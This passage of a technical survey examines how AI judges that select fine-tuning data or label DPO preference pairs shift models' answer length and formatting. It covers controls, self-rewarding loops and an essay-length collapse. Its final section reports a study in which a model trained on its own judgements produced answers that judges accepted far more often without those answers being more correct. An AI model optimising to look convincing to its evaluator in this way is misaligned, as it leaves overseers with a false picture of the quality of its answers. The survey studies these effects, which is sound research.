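But the result doesn't show that AlpaGasus owed its gains to length. Most of the 1,000 longest examples scored only 3.5, well below the AlpaGasus threshold, so the two rules chose largely different data. ChatGPT was told to score accuracy, which may have limited the effect of length. With Llama 2 13B, judge selection raised the win rate while the answers became slightly shorter. These gains are small, however, and Yin and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points for win rates in this range. The full dataset also differs from the selected ones in size.

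The table also shows that the same training data can change answer length differently in different models. Compared with training on all of Alpaca, training on the judge's top 1,000 examples made answers 27% longer with Llama 2 7B, 12% longer with Mistral and 3% shorter with Llama 2 13B.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the longest examples helped only because AI judges like long answers. They prompted the Mistral models to write answers of similar length, and both judges still preferred the model trained on the longest examples. They also told human evaluators to ignore length, and the model trained on the longest examples won 71.0% of 425 comparisons with the full-data Llama 2 7B model. The evaluators may not have ignored length completely, but the two tests together suggest that the long examples taught the model something besides length, perhaps more detail or better structure.

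### Random and length-based controls

A random subset of the same size is the natural control for a filtered dataset. It has about the same rate of every feature as the full dataset, so a difference between a model trained on it and one trained on the filtered data must come from the selection or from chance.

Random selection is hard to beat. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) compared several methods of selecting 10,000 examples against five random draws and found none significantly better than random. *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) found that selection strategies often failed to beat random baselines consistently across datasets and budgets, and that selection could cost more than training on everything. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) found that many methods also perform poorly as the datasets grow.

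One reason is that a filter can discard variety. *Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) tested five ways of selecting difficult examples, none of which used an AI judge. It grouped examples by similar content and measured how far each selected subset departed from the full dataset's mix of groups. The further a subset departed, the less accurate the resulting model tended to be, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Random subsets stayed closest to the original mix. A judge's filter can lose variety in the same way, as AlpaGasus's did with coding.

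*Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared judge-based, random and length-based selection. Each method selected 54,888 examples from the same pool. The table gives the trained models' average scores on five benchmarks.

| Selection rule | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge score, following AlpaGasus | 48.8 | 52.3 |
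| Random | 48.3 | 54.7 |
| Longest answers | 42.7 | 57.0 |

The ranking reverses between the two models. Mistral's low score for the longest answers comes almost entirely from MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which it scored 25.4%, about the same as guessing. On the other four benchmarks, it averaged 47.0 with the longest answers and 47.2 with random ones. Each result comes from a single run, and two Mistral runs on the full dataset differed by about 15 points on MMLU, so the table isn't enough to determine which rule is best.

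The pool was also unfavourable to the judge, because it contained only examples that GPT-4o mini had already scored 0 to 2 out of 5. Models trained on the examples scored 3 to 5 outperformed models trained on this whole pool by 4.6 points with Mistral and 4.2 with Llama, so the judge's scores carried some information about quality. But compared with training on the full dataset, keeping only the high-scoring examples gained 1.6 points with Mistral and lost 0.8 with Llama, and these differences could be due to chance.

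Two studies are more favourable to selection by judges. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on Llama 3 8B's answers worked better when DeepSeek-V3 filtered the answers than when they were selected at random, except at some intermediate dataset sizes. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) compared datasets selected by a judge using different scoring formats with random subsets of the same size. Several of the judge-selected datasets produced better models than random selection, according to at least three of four evaluation judges. The largest gains were equivalent to winning on about nine more prompts in 100.

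*The Format is the Filter* also measured the trained models' own answers, which is one of the more direct ways to test for drift. Models trained on judge-selected data wrote 1,044 to 1,257 characters on average, compared with 1,072 to 1,113 for the random controls. They used Markdown in 38–46% of answers, compared with 36–40% for the controls. Adjusting for length and Markdown changed the measured advantage over random selection by less than two prompts in 100. In this experiment, judge selection caused little drift in either feature, and neither explains the gain. However, the evaluators were all AI models, so they and the judge that selected the data may share a preference for some other feature.

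A length-matched control would test this directly. For each example the judge selects, the developer draws a random example of about the same length, then trains a second model on the random examples. If the judge-selected data still produces a better model, length can't be the whole explanation. Length-matched training sets seem to be rare, and *The Format is the Filter* instead adjusts for length after training.

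Matching on length also removes any real benefit of longer examples. For models that reason step by step, *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) compared 4,000 of the longest reasoning examples with 4,000 of the shortest, and the longest produced better models. A judge's preference for long examples might be partly justified in that setting, so the comparison still needs a random control as well as a length-matched one.

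### Training on high-scoring answers with added biases

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, deliberately added biases to the training answers, whereas the studies discussed so far take whatever biases the judge has. They began with 50 questions whose answers GPT-4o had scored highly. They had GPT-4o rewrite the answers to add features such as wordiness, needless detail or an emotional tone, and kept only the rewrites that it still scored at least 9 out of 10. They trained on the highest-scoring biased answer to each question.

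They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on either clean or biased answers and had it answer 92 other questions. GPT-4o and JudgeLM (a smaller model trained as a judge) scored its answers out of 10.

| Training answers | GPT-4o's average score | JudgeLM's average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.06 | 8.18 |
| 10 clean | 8.85 | 8.41 |
| 10 biased | 8.26 | 8.70 |
| 50 clean | 8.86 | 8.51 |
| 50 biased | 8.46 | 8.57 |

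Fine-tuning on ten clean answers raised the model's average score from GPT-4o by 0.79 points, while fine-tuning on ten biased ones raised it by only 0.20, even though GPT-4o had given both sets of answers high scores. A high score for a biased answer therefore doesn't guarantee that the same judge will give a high score to a model trained on it.

Gao and colleagues report only the judges' scores, not how often the trained models were wordy or emotional, so the experiment doesn't show that the models failed to pick up the added features. The models may have copied these features and lost points with GPT-4o for doing so. JudgeLM gave higher scores to the models trained on biased answers, which fits that explanation, although with 50 examples the difference was only 0.06 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that JudgeLM rewards some of the added style.

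The difference also disappeared when the 50 answers made up less than 5% of the training data. With 1,000 ordinary Alpaca examples added, GPT-4o gave the model trained on clean answers a score of 8.74 and the one trained on biased answers 8.79.

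## Training on preference pairs labelled by a judge

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model only the answers a judge chose. Preference training also shows it the answers the judge rejected, and the model learns from the differences between the two. If the chosen answers have more headings than the rejected ones, the model can learn to write more headings, even if headings did not affect the judge's choices.

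### How developers build the pairs

Developers usually sample several answers to each prompt from the model they are about to train, then pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. The LLM-jp-4 developers did this with four answers per prompt, and several of the experiments below use five.

The two answers can also come from different models. A judge then labels each pair, or the developer skips the judge and always chooses the stronger model's answer. *Olmo 3* skips the judge for its Think models, which reason before they answer. Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen answer, and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. Further supervised fine-tuning on the 32B model's answers had made the Olmo model worse, but it could still learn from the contrast between those answers and the weaker ones.

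Without a judge there is no judge bias, but the labels can still favour a surface feature. Suppose the stronger model uses bold type in 80% of its answers and the weaker one in 30%. Someone who saw only the bold type could guess which answer was chosen 75% of the time. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, derive the general rule. If the two models show a feature independently at rates $p_c$ and $p_r$, the accuracy of the guess is

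$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

Curci and colleagues compared such fixed pairings with an existing dataset in which a judge ranked answers from many models. The chosen answer was longer in 55% of the judged pairs, compared with 82% of pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B and 87% of pairs from two Gemma 2 models. Pairs from OLMo 2 models had no such skew in length, but for one OLMo 2 pairing, a simple classifier using only formatting marks could largely separate the chosen from the rejected answers to maths problems.

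Training on the judged pairs raised OLMo 2 1B's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training on the fixed pairings lowered it by 0.1 points on average. A larger pool of models explains part of the advantage. When the researchers drew pairs from nine models without a judge, three of four trained models did better than with fixed pairings, but still much worse than with judged data. An imperfect judge with varied candidates can therefore give less skewed labels than a rule that uses no judge.

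### Why extreme pairs widen surface differences

Best-of-n moves a feature away from the base policy's average by $\rho\,s\,m_n$ if scores and the feature are jointly normal, as described earlier. Taking the worst answer moves it equally far in the other direction. The average gap between chosen and rejected answers is therefore

$$\text{gap} = 2\,\rho\, s\, m_n.$$

The earlier example had a standard deviation of 100 words in length and a correlation of 0.3 between length and the judge's score. With those values, the pairs look like this:

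| Answers sampled per prompt | Average length gap | Pairs in which the longer answer is chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 words | 60% |
| 5 | 70 words | 69% |
| 20 | 112 words | 79% |
| 200 | 165 words | 89% |

Every row uses the same judge, whose preference for length is fairly weak. But with 200 answers per prompt, a model that learned only to prefer longer answers would agree with the label nine times out of ten.

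The quality gap widens at the same rate, so the better answer is also easier to identify in extreme pairs. But a rule based on length is probably easier to learn than one based on quality, and it would apply to every prompt.

Some direct evidence suggests that models learn whatever differences the pairs contain. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, had GPT-4o mini name the three most prominent differences between the chosen and rejected answers in 200 training pairs, then do the same for 200 pairs of answers written by Llama 2 7B before and after DPO. The two distributions of differences were similar, both for relevant features such as helpfulness and for irrelevant ones such as tone. This analysis covers only one training run, and GPT-4o mini may tend to name the same few features whatever it compares, which would make the distributions look more alike than they are.

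### Alternatives to the highest and lowest scores

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested whether pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers works best. They sampled 200 answers to each prompt and scored them with the reward model ArmoRM. From each set they took seven answers: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They then trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings.

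The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 when the chosen answer was always the highest-scoring of the 200.

| Rejected answer | Llama 3 8B, base | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 200 | 16.8% | 43.1% | 15.9% | 33.5% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 19.1% | 48.1% | 19.6% | 34.2% |
| One standard deviation below the mean | 18.6% | 47.8% | 17.3% | 31.7% |
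| Two standard deviations above the mean | 10.6% | 25.9% | 8.0% | 19.8% |

For all four models, rejecting an answer two standard deviations below the mean score worked better than rejecting the worst one. Pairs of answers with scores too close together worked worst.

Few developers can afford to generate 200 answers per prompt, so Xiao and colleagues propose a simpler rule. The rejected answer is the worst of five random answers, and the chosen answer is the best of as many as the budget allows. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for an answer two standard deviations below the mean. Under a normal distribution, it averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below. That is closer to the third row of the table, but that row's results are also good for the Llama models.

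With 400 answers per prompt, this rule gave Llama 3 8B Instruct a win rate of 49.1%, compared with 42.0% when it was trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 400. Earlier work had already reached 48.2% by pairing the highest and lowest of five answers. The rule prevents the damage from extreme pairs, but using 80 times as many answers raised the win rate by less than one percentage point.

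Surface features may explain why pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers worked badly, but the experiment doesn't establish this. These pairs gave the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues see as a possible sign of overfitting, and an easy cue such as length would also lower the loss. Alternatively, the worst of 200 answers may often be broken or off topic, so the model learns little by avoiding it. The researchers focus on win rates and don't compare the lengths or formatting of the trained models' answers. Controlling win rates for length also doesn't fully remove its effect. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a case in which telling one model to write shorter or longer answers moved its length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%.

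Huang and Goyal take a different approach and look for pairs with a large difference in reward but few other differences. They score each pair by

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1},$$

where $r_\Delta$ is the difference in reward, $e_\Delta$ is the number of token edits needed to turn one answer into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the difference between the log-probabilities that the base policy gives them. They then pick the highest-scoring pair from the existing answers.

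For Llama 3.2 1B, this reduced the average edit distance from 434 to 356 tokens and the reward difference by about 15%, while the length-controlled win rate rose from 22.8% to 24.8%. For Llama 2 7B, the win rate barely changed, but it fell from 22.4% to 14.8% when the researchers ignored the reward and picked the most similar pairs. Nearly identical answers have few useful differences to learn from, as well as few misleading ones.

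*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that the quality of the chosen answer matters most, and that stronger contrast between chosen and rejected answers helps mainly by improving the chosen ones. The results for Llama 3 8B Instruct only partly fit that conclusion. When the chosen answers stayed the same, changing the rejected ones moved the win rate from 25.9% to 48.1%.

### Which formats GPT-4 and people preferred

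Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, traced format preferences from labels to a reward model and then to a trained model. In 49,865 existing comparisons by Chatbot Arena users, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. In 169,927 existing AlpacaEval comparisons judged by GPT-4, the preferred answers averaged 325 words and the others 239.

Both people and GPT-4 favoured longer answers, bold type, lists, exclamation marks and affirmative openings such as "Sure". GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger, and it also favoured emojis and links, which people did not. The comparison is approximate because the people and GPT-4 judged different answers from different models.

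The researchers then tested GPT-4 Turbo, but not people, on 200 pairs per feature. They made each pair by removing only that feature from an answer. Counting a tie as half a win, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the answer with bold type 89.5% of the time. The figures were 88.8% for affirmative openings, 87.3% for links, 86.8% for emojis, 80.5% for exclamation marks and 75.8% for lists.

Format preferences were weaker in UltraFeedback, although GPT-4 labelled that dataset too. GPT-4 had to score instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this reduced the influence of format.

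### How few biased pairs can tilt a reward model

Zhang and colleagues next removed every pair with bold type or lists from a set of UltraFeedback comparisons and trained a reward model on the rest. They then added a few pairs in which the chosen answer had bold type or a list and the rejected answer was the same except for that formatting. The table shows how often the resulting reward models preferred the formatted answer.

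| Biased pairs added | Preference for bold type | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The set had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.70% is no more than about 500 pairs and 0.14% about 100.

These conditions made the bias unusually easy to learn. The added pairs differed only in format, so only format could explain their labels, and no other pair contained the feature, so none contradicted them. The researchers also built the test pairs the same way as the added ones. In an ordinary dataset, some plain answers beat formatted ones, so the same number of biased pairs would probably have less effect. Still, the experiment shows that the overall share of biased labels in a dataset is a poor predictor of how strongly a reward model will pick up the bias.

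### From the reward model to the output

When these reward models were used to choose the best of n responses from Llama 3 8B Instruct, the shares of answers with bold type and lists rose with n for every reward model, including the one trained without biased pairs. With a reward model biased towards both features, the share of answers with bold type rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

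These increases are smaller than one might expect from the bias test. That reward model preferred bold type in 83% of the test pairs. If it did so for every mixed pair of ordinary answers, the two-candidate formula would predict a rise of 16 points at $n = 2$, more than the nine points observed over the whole range of $n$. The test pairs were identical apart from format, so even a small bonus for bold type could determine which answer the model preferred. Ordinary answers also differ in content, and those differences often outweigh the bonus. A bias score from matched pairs is therefore a poor substitute for $q$, the judge's preference among the real candidates.

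For DPO, the researchers sampled five answers per prompt, paired the best with the worst, and trained with $\beta = 0.1$. In the first experiment, four reward models labelled the same answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct. All four trained models used more bold type and lists than before training, and those trained on labels from reward models with a stronger bias towards bold type used more of it. Only the labels differed between the runs, so this is good evidence that a bias in the labels carries over to the trained model's own answers.

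The second experiment started from an earlier version of Llama 3 8B that had received only supervised fine-tuning and rarely used bold type. DPO with the reward model biased towards bold type and lists raised the share of answers with bold type from 0.37% to 4.2%, and with lists from 27.0% to 44.8%. Both final shares are far below the nearly 100% that the $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$ factor would give at the optimum.

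The rise in bold type is still striking because few pairs could have contributed to it. If 0.37% of the sampled answers contained bold type, at most about 1,100 of the 60,000 prompts had such an answer among their five. A rare feature can therefore become more than ten times as common through pairs that make up less than 2% of the training data.

These experiments give stronger evidence of drift than of amplification, because no people chose among the same candidates. The figures therefore don't show how much formatting a human selector would have added.

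### Length, paragraph breaks and bold text after DPO

Zhang and colleagues deliberately planted their strongest biases. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) also measured the effects of training on preferences from ordinary public reward models. Three of these models scored five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. They then trained Gemma 2 9B on the pairs with $\beta = 0.1$ and examined its answers to the MT-Bench questions.

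| Reward model | Pairs in which the longer answer was chosen | Characters per answer | Paragraph breaks | Bold markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | – | 1,323 | 7.80 | 14.82 |
| GRM (2B) | 54.9% | 1,538 | 8.62 | 21.22 |
| FsfairX (7B) | 63.2% | 1,612 | 7.85 | 18.64 |
| INF (70B) | 50.8% | 1,669 | 8.06 | 19.77 |

Answers became 16% to 26% longer. They had 26% to 43% more bold markers (the double asterisks that open and close bold text in Markdown) and 1% to 11% more paragraph breaks.

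Longer responses account for much of the change in formatting. Per 1,000 characters, bold markers rose from 11.2 to 13.8 with GRM, but only to 11.6 with FsfairX and 11.8 with INF. Paragraph breaks per 1,000 characters fell with all three, from 5.9 to between 4.8 and 5.6, and paragraphs became longer. The trained models wrote more paragraphs because they wrote more text, so correcting for paragraph breaks alone would not address the cause.

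Some of the extra length may have been useful. The trained models won 57% to 62% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, up from 40%, and their length-controlled win rates rose. But GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge, so these results can't rule out that it and the training judge both prefer longer answers.

The INF model's labels were almost perfectly balanced on length, yet training on them produced the longest answers. This may be because the percentage counts the pairs in which the chosen answer is longer and ignores how much longer it is. If the chosen answer is much longer in half the pairs and slightly shorter in the other half, chosen answers are still longer on average. The trained model may also have learned to write longer answers because the labels favoured something that takes space, such as bold text. Among pairs that differed in bold text, the chosen answer had more of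 it in 66.8%. DPO itself may also change length.

### DPO's own effect on length

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum. The implicit reward in DPO is therefore also a sum:

$$\text{implicit reward} = \beta\,\left(d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_{|y|}\right),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $d_t$ is the log-probability of the token at position $t$ under the model in training minus its log-probability under the reference policy, given the prompt and the tokens before it.

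Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit reward rises by 0.4 for a 200-token answer and by 0.8 for a 400-token answer. If the longer answer is the chosen one, this lowers the loss without teaching the model anything about quality. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from the gradient of the loss, which pushes a model towards verbosity when chosen answers are systematically longer.

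*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park et al., 2024) was an early study of this effect. According to the summary in *Reward Bias Substitution*, the implicit reward correlated only weakly with length on the preference data, but substantially on answers sampled from the trained model. A developer who checked only the training pairs would have missed most of the problem.

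Two remedies change the training objective. One divides each answer's log-probability by its length, so that the implicit reward becomes an average per token. Curci and colleagues trained with such a loss, and their fixed pairings still gave poor results, so removing the dependence on length doesn't remove other surface cues. The other is Park and colleagues' explicit length penalty. It made answers shorter, but in 11 of 12 settings length still explained 19% to 37% of the variance in the implicit reward on the model's own answers. In tests with human labels reported in *BA-DPO* (2026), the penalty removed 77% to 89% of DPO's length increase, but the trained model then preferred the shorter answer.

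Researchers therefore have to examine the labels and the objective separately. They can check the labels before training by counting how often the chosen answer is longer, and by how much. To see the effect of the objective, they have to sample new answers from the trained model.

### When the judge chose shorter answers

DPO doesn't always make answers longer. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, the independent researcher Dongwu Qian used DPO to make a small model's Chinese essays sound less artificial, and the essays became far too short.

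Qwen3 0.6B, after some further pre-training, wrote eight responses to each of 32 prompts asking for essays of about 300 characters. Qian paired essays on the same prompt whose lengths differed by no more than 100 characters, and GLM-5.3-Flash judged each pair in both orders. Of the 307 pairs with consistent verdicts, Qian put 240 in the training set and held out 67. The judge chose the shorter essay in 68% of the 307 pairs.

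| Training pairs | Weight of the added supervised term | Median characters | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 237 | – |
| 89 | 0 | 151 | 83.3% |
| 240 | 0 | 75 | not tested |
| 90, differing by at most 30 characters | 0 | 121 | not tested |
| 240 | 0.3 | 173 | not tested |
| 240 | 0.1 | 156 | 77.1% |

In the first run, the judge preferred the trained model's essays in 18 of 24 comparisons and the original's in two, with four ties. The trained model no longer repeated phrases, the fault the judge had flagged most, but the median length of its essays fell by more than a third. Training on all 240 pairs for more steps reduced the median to 75 characters, a quarter of the length requested in the prompt. This was outside the acceptable range Qian had set in advance, so Qian rejected the model without testing its win rate.

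The collapse was much larger than the length differences in the data, where no chosen essay was more than 100 characters shorter than its rejected partner. The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between the two essays' implicit rewards. Suppose the chosen essay has 200 tokens and the rejected one 250, and training lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.02. At $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen essay loses 0.4 in implicit reward and the rejected one loses 0.5, so the loss improves although both essays have become less likely. The model must then give more probability to other texts, which can be much shorter than either essay. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes a related asymmetry, in which DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers faster than it raises that of chosen ones. Qian didn't measure these probabilities, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

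### Why near-equal lengths did not cure it

Qian tried balancing length across the whole dataset, which did not help. Qian then used only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 30 characters, and there is no sign that this helped either. That run used 90 pairs and had a median length of 121 characters, compared with 151 for the first run, which used 89 ordinary pairs and a similar number of steps. The first run is a fairer comparison than the median of 75, against which 121 looks like an improvement.

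One reason is that the labels still favoured shorter essays. Even when two essays were within 30 characters of each other in length, the judge chose the shorter one 62% of the time. The loss responds to this repeated preference, however small the difference in length.

The other reason, which Qian emphasises, is that a colloquial style tends to be brief. A model that learns to sound more like speech will write shorter essays even if the two essays in every training pair are the same length, because matching on length removes only the direct cue and leaves every feature that correlates with it.

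### Repairing the collapse with a supervised term

The repair adds an ordinary supervised loss on the chosen essay $y_w$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - w\,\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x).$$

The added term rises if the chosen essay becomes less likely, so making both essays less likely no longer lowers the loss as easily. The term also encourages the model to write essays of realistic length. The weight $w$ sets the term's strength.

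With $w = 0.3$, the median length recovered to 173 characters, but the essays lost the colloquial style that the training was meant to produce. With $w = 0.1$, the essays kept the style and had a median length of 156 characters. These medians come from Qian's table, which compares every model under the same settings. Qian's text gives higher figures, 246 and 213 characters respectively.

According to the table, the repair prevented the collapse but not the drift. The final model's essays are about a third shorter than the original model's, roughly half the requested length, and barely longer than those from the first run, which had no added term. In a comparison between the two, the final model won 47.9%, counting ties as half, which is indistinguishable from an even result. The larger dataset did make the essays more colloquial by Qian's automatic measures.

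Qian attributes the skew in the labels to the judge's preference for short essays, but there are too few human ratings to confirm this. A 0.6B model often repeats itself, and has more room to do so in a longer essay, so the shorter essay may often have been better. In that case, much of the 68% would reflect quality, and the collapse would come mainly from how DPO extended a reasonable preference. The 75-character essays fail either way, because the prompt asked for four times that length.

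The case comes from one author, one judge, one very small model and one genre, with a single training run for each recipe and only eight held-out test prompts. It is therefore better evidence that such a collapse can happen than of how often it does. The warning sign was easy to detect, though. Qian could have counted how often the judge chose the shorter response before training, and measuring the length of 32 new essays was enough to reject the model.

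## Repeated rounds of selection and training

The experiments described so far trained a model once on answers selected by a judge, but developers can also repeat the process. In each round, the current model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge selects among them, and the developer trains the model on the selected answers. The resulting model then writes the answers for the next round. The judge can be a separate model or the model in training. In both cases, the model's drift in one round carries over into the next.

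### Five rounds with a 65% preference

In the earlier example, 30% of the base policy's answers were formatted, formatted and plain answers were equally good, and the judge picked the formatted one in 65% of mixed pairs. One round of best-of-2 raised the formatted share to 36.3%. If the developer fine-tunes the model on the selected answers and repeats the process, the one-step formula applies again from the new share:

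$$p' = p + 2p(1-p)(q - \tfrac12)$$

| Rounds | Judge picks formatted in 53% of mixed pairs | Judge picks formatted in 65% of mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 31% | 36% |
| 2 | 33% | 43% |
| 3 | 34% | 51% |
| 4 | 35% | 58% |
| 5 | 37% | 65% |
| 10 | 44% | 91% |

Selection by quality alone would leave the share at 30% in every round, so the judge's bias toward formatting causes the whole rise. After three rounds, the 65% judge has raised the share to 51%, the same level a judge that always chose formatting would reach in one round.

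Repeated rounds can also make rare features much more common, even when a single round of best-of-n with few candidates has little effect. If 1% of answers have a feature, one round of best-of-2 with the 65% judge adds only 0.3 percentage points, but after ten rounds the share is about 13%.

The calculation assumes that each new model reproduces the selected data exactly, formatting its answers just as often, and that the judge's preference never changes. Real training can fall short of its data or overshoot it, as when Qian's essays shrank to 75 characters, and that error would also carry over into the next round.

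### Where the process ends

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses this loop for any number of candidates. In the paper's model, the selector picks an answer with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward. With two candidates and a yes-or-no feature, the paper's result reduces to the formula above.

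The average of $e^{r}$, where $r$ is an answer's reward, provably rises every round, by an amount that depends on how much $e^{r}$ varies among the model's answers. The process ends when the model produces only the highest-reward answers that the initial model could produce. By then the rewards no longer vary, and the model has lost much of its diversity.

With many candidates per round, $t$ rounds have the same effect as penalized training with $\beta = 1/t$. In the example, one round gives a formatted share of 44%, the ceiling that best-of-n approached when quality followed a Gumbel distribution. Further rounds raise the share past that ceiling, to 90% after five rounds and 99.5% after ten, the same as penalized training with $\beta = 0.1$.

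Adding unselected data limits the drift. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model stays within a bounded distance of the reference data if every round of training includes a fixed share of that data. In the best-of-2 example, if half of each round's training data comes from the original base policy, the share of formatted responses settles at 37% instead of rising towards 100%.

A judge may also prefer a particular value of a feature rather than as much of it as possible. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu et al., 2025) studies a judge that only accepts or rejects each example. In the paper's main model, a linear regression, the judge has a slightly wrong estimate of the true parameters and accepts examples that are consistent with that estimate. Early rounds can improve the trained model because the filter removes noisy examples. Over many rounds, however,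 the trained model converges to the judge's estimate, including its error. Making the filter stricter changes the speed of convergence but not the result.

If the judge always prefers the longer answer, the first theory predicts that answers will grow until they reach the longest the model could originally write. The second predicts that they will stop growing at the judge's ideal length. Both theories assume that the judge never changes. Most of the supporting experiments use simple synthetic data or small images, although Yi and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with 135 million parameters.

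### Answer length in two self-judging systems

Two systems from 2024 show how answer length changed over several rounds when the same model wrote and judged the answers. For the first, *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on human-written answers and examples of judging. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each out of 5, averaging three verdicts. The researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, trained the model on these pairs with DPO at $\beta = 0.1$, and repeated the process once with the new model.

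*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) extended the method to four rounds with Llama 3 8B Instruct and added a rule to control length. The table gives the average answer length. The second column is in characters, and the first appears to be too, but the two systems started from different models.

| Rounds of DPO | Self-Rewarding | Meta-Rewarding, with length control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,092 | 1,943 |
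| 1 | 1,552 | 1,949 |
| 2 | 2,552 | 2,001 |
| 3 | – | 2,064 |
| 4 | – | 2,003 |

Self-Rewarding answers became 42% longer in the first round and another 64% longer in the second. Their win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, and Yuan and colleagues note that length may have contributed. Without a reference judge's selections from the same answers, nobody can tell how much of the added length came from amplifying the judge's bias toward longer answers. DPO can also lengthen answers by itself.

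The model's agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 80.4% after the first round. A judge can therefore become slightly more accurate overall while the model trained on its verdicts writes much longer answers. Self-preference can't explain the increase in length, since the model wrote all the candidates.

The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning on 11,254 answers that the model had rated 5 out of 5. This didn't improve the model, which won 29% of comparisons while the baseline won 30%. They don't report whether this training made the model's answers longer.

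The length rule in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* treats answers with similar scores as equally good. Suppose the best answer to a prompt scores 5 and the worst scores 3. If the developer sets the width of each tier to 10% of that range, the top tier contains answers scoring at least 4.8, and the bottom tier contains those scoring 3.2 or less. The shortest answer in the top tier becomes the chosen answer, and the longest in the bottom tier becomes the rejected one.

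In the fourth round, the average answer length fell from 2,064 characters to 2,003 with the rule and rose to 2,212 without it. Length also depended on the width of the tiers. In a version without the extra judge training, answers went from 1,967 characters before that round to 2,005 with a width of 10% and 1,806 with a width of 30%. These tests removed or changed the rule for only one round, so they don't show how length would have grown over four uncontrolled rounds.

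The system also trained the model to judge. Acting as a "meta-judge", the model compared two of its own verdicts on the same answer and picked the one it considered better. These choices became preference pairs for DPO. The model picked the verdict that gave the answer the higher score 63% of the time at first, and 98% of the time after one round of training. The average score that the model gave to a fixed set of answers rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds.

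The constant 65% preference in the example may therefore be too optimistic if the judge is also being trained, because the preference can grow. But as scores cluster near 5, they differ less between answers, which weakens selection. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Length is easy to measure, but a judge may also favour answers that merely look correct. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this with grade-school maths problems, for which a program can check the final answer. (This is a different Zhou from the one whose team tested 18 judges.)

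In each of two rounds, Qwen3 4B wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and judged them without seeing the correct answers. Zhou trained the model with DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. The prompt suppressed written reasoning, which kept accuracy low. Zhou then tested the model on 1,319 other questions and compared the judge's verdicts with the correct answers, which the training had not used either.

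Averaged over three runs, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In a longer test on 128 questions, the acceptance rate stayed near 90% over five rounds, and accuracy remained flat. A developer who relied on the judge would have wrongly concluded that the answers had improved greatly.

To test whether DPO itself was responsible, Zhou repeated the training with correct answers as the preferred responses. In this comparison, judge-based training raised the acceptance rate by 14 percentage points without improving accuracy, while training on correctness left the acceptance rate roughly unchanged and raised accuracy by about three points. Because the control selects responses by a reference judgement, the experiment measures amplification and not only drift.

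Other judges also accepted more of the wrong answers after training, although none of them had taken part in it.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
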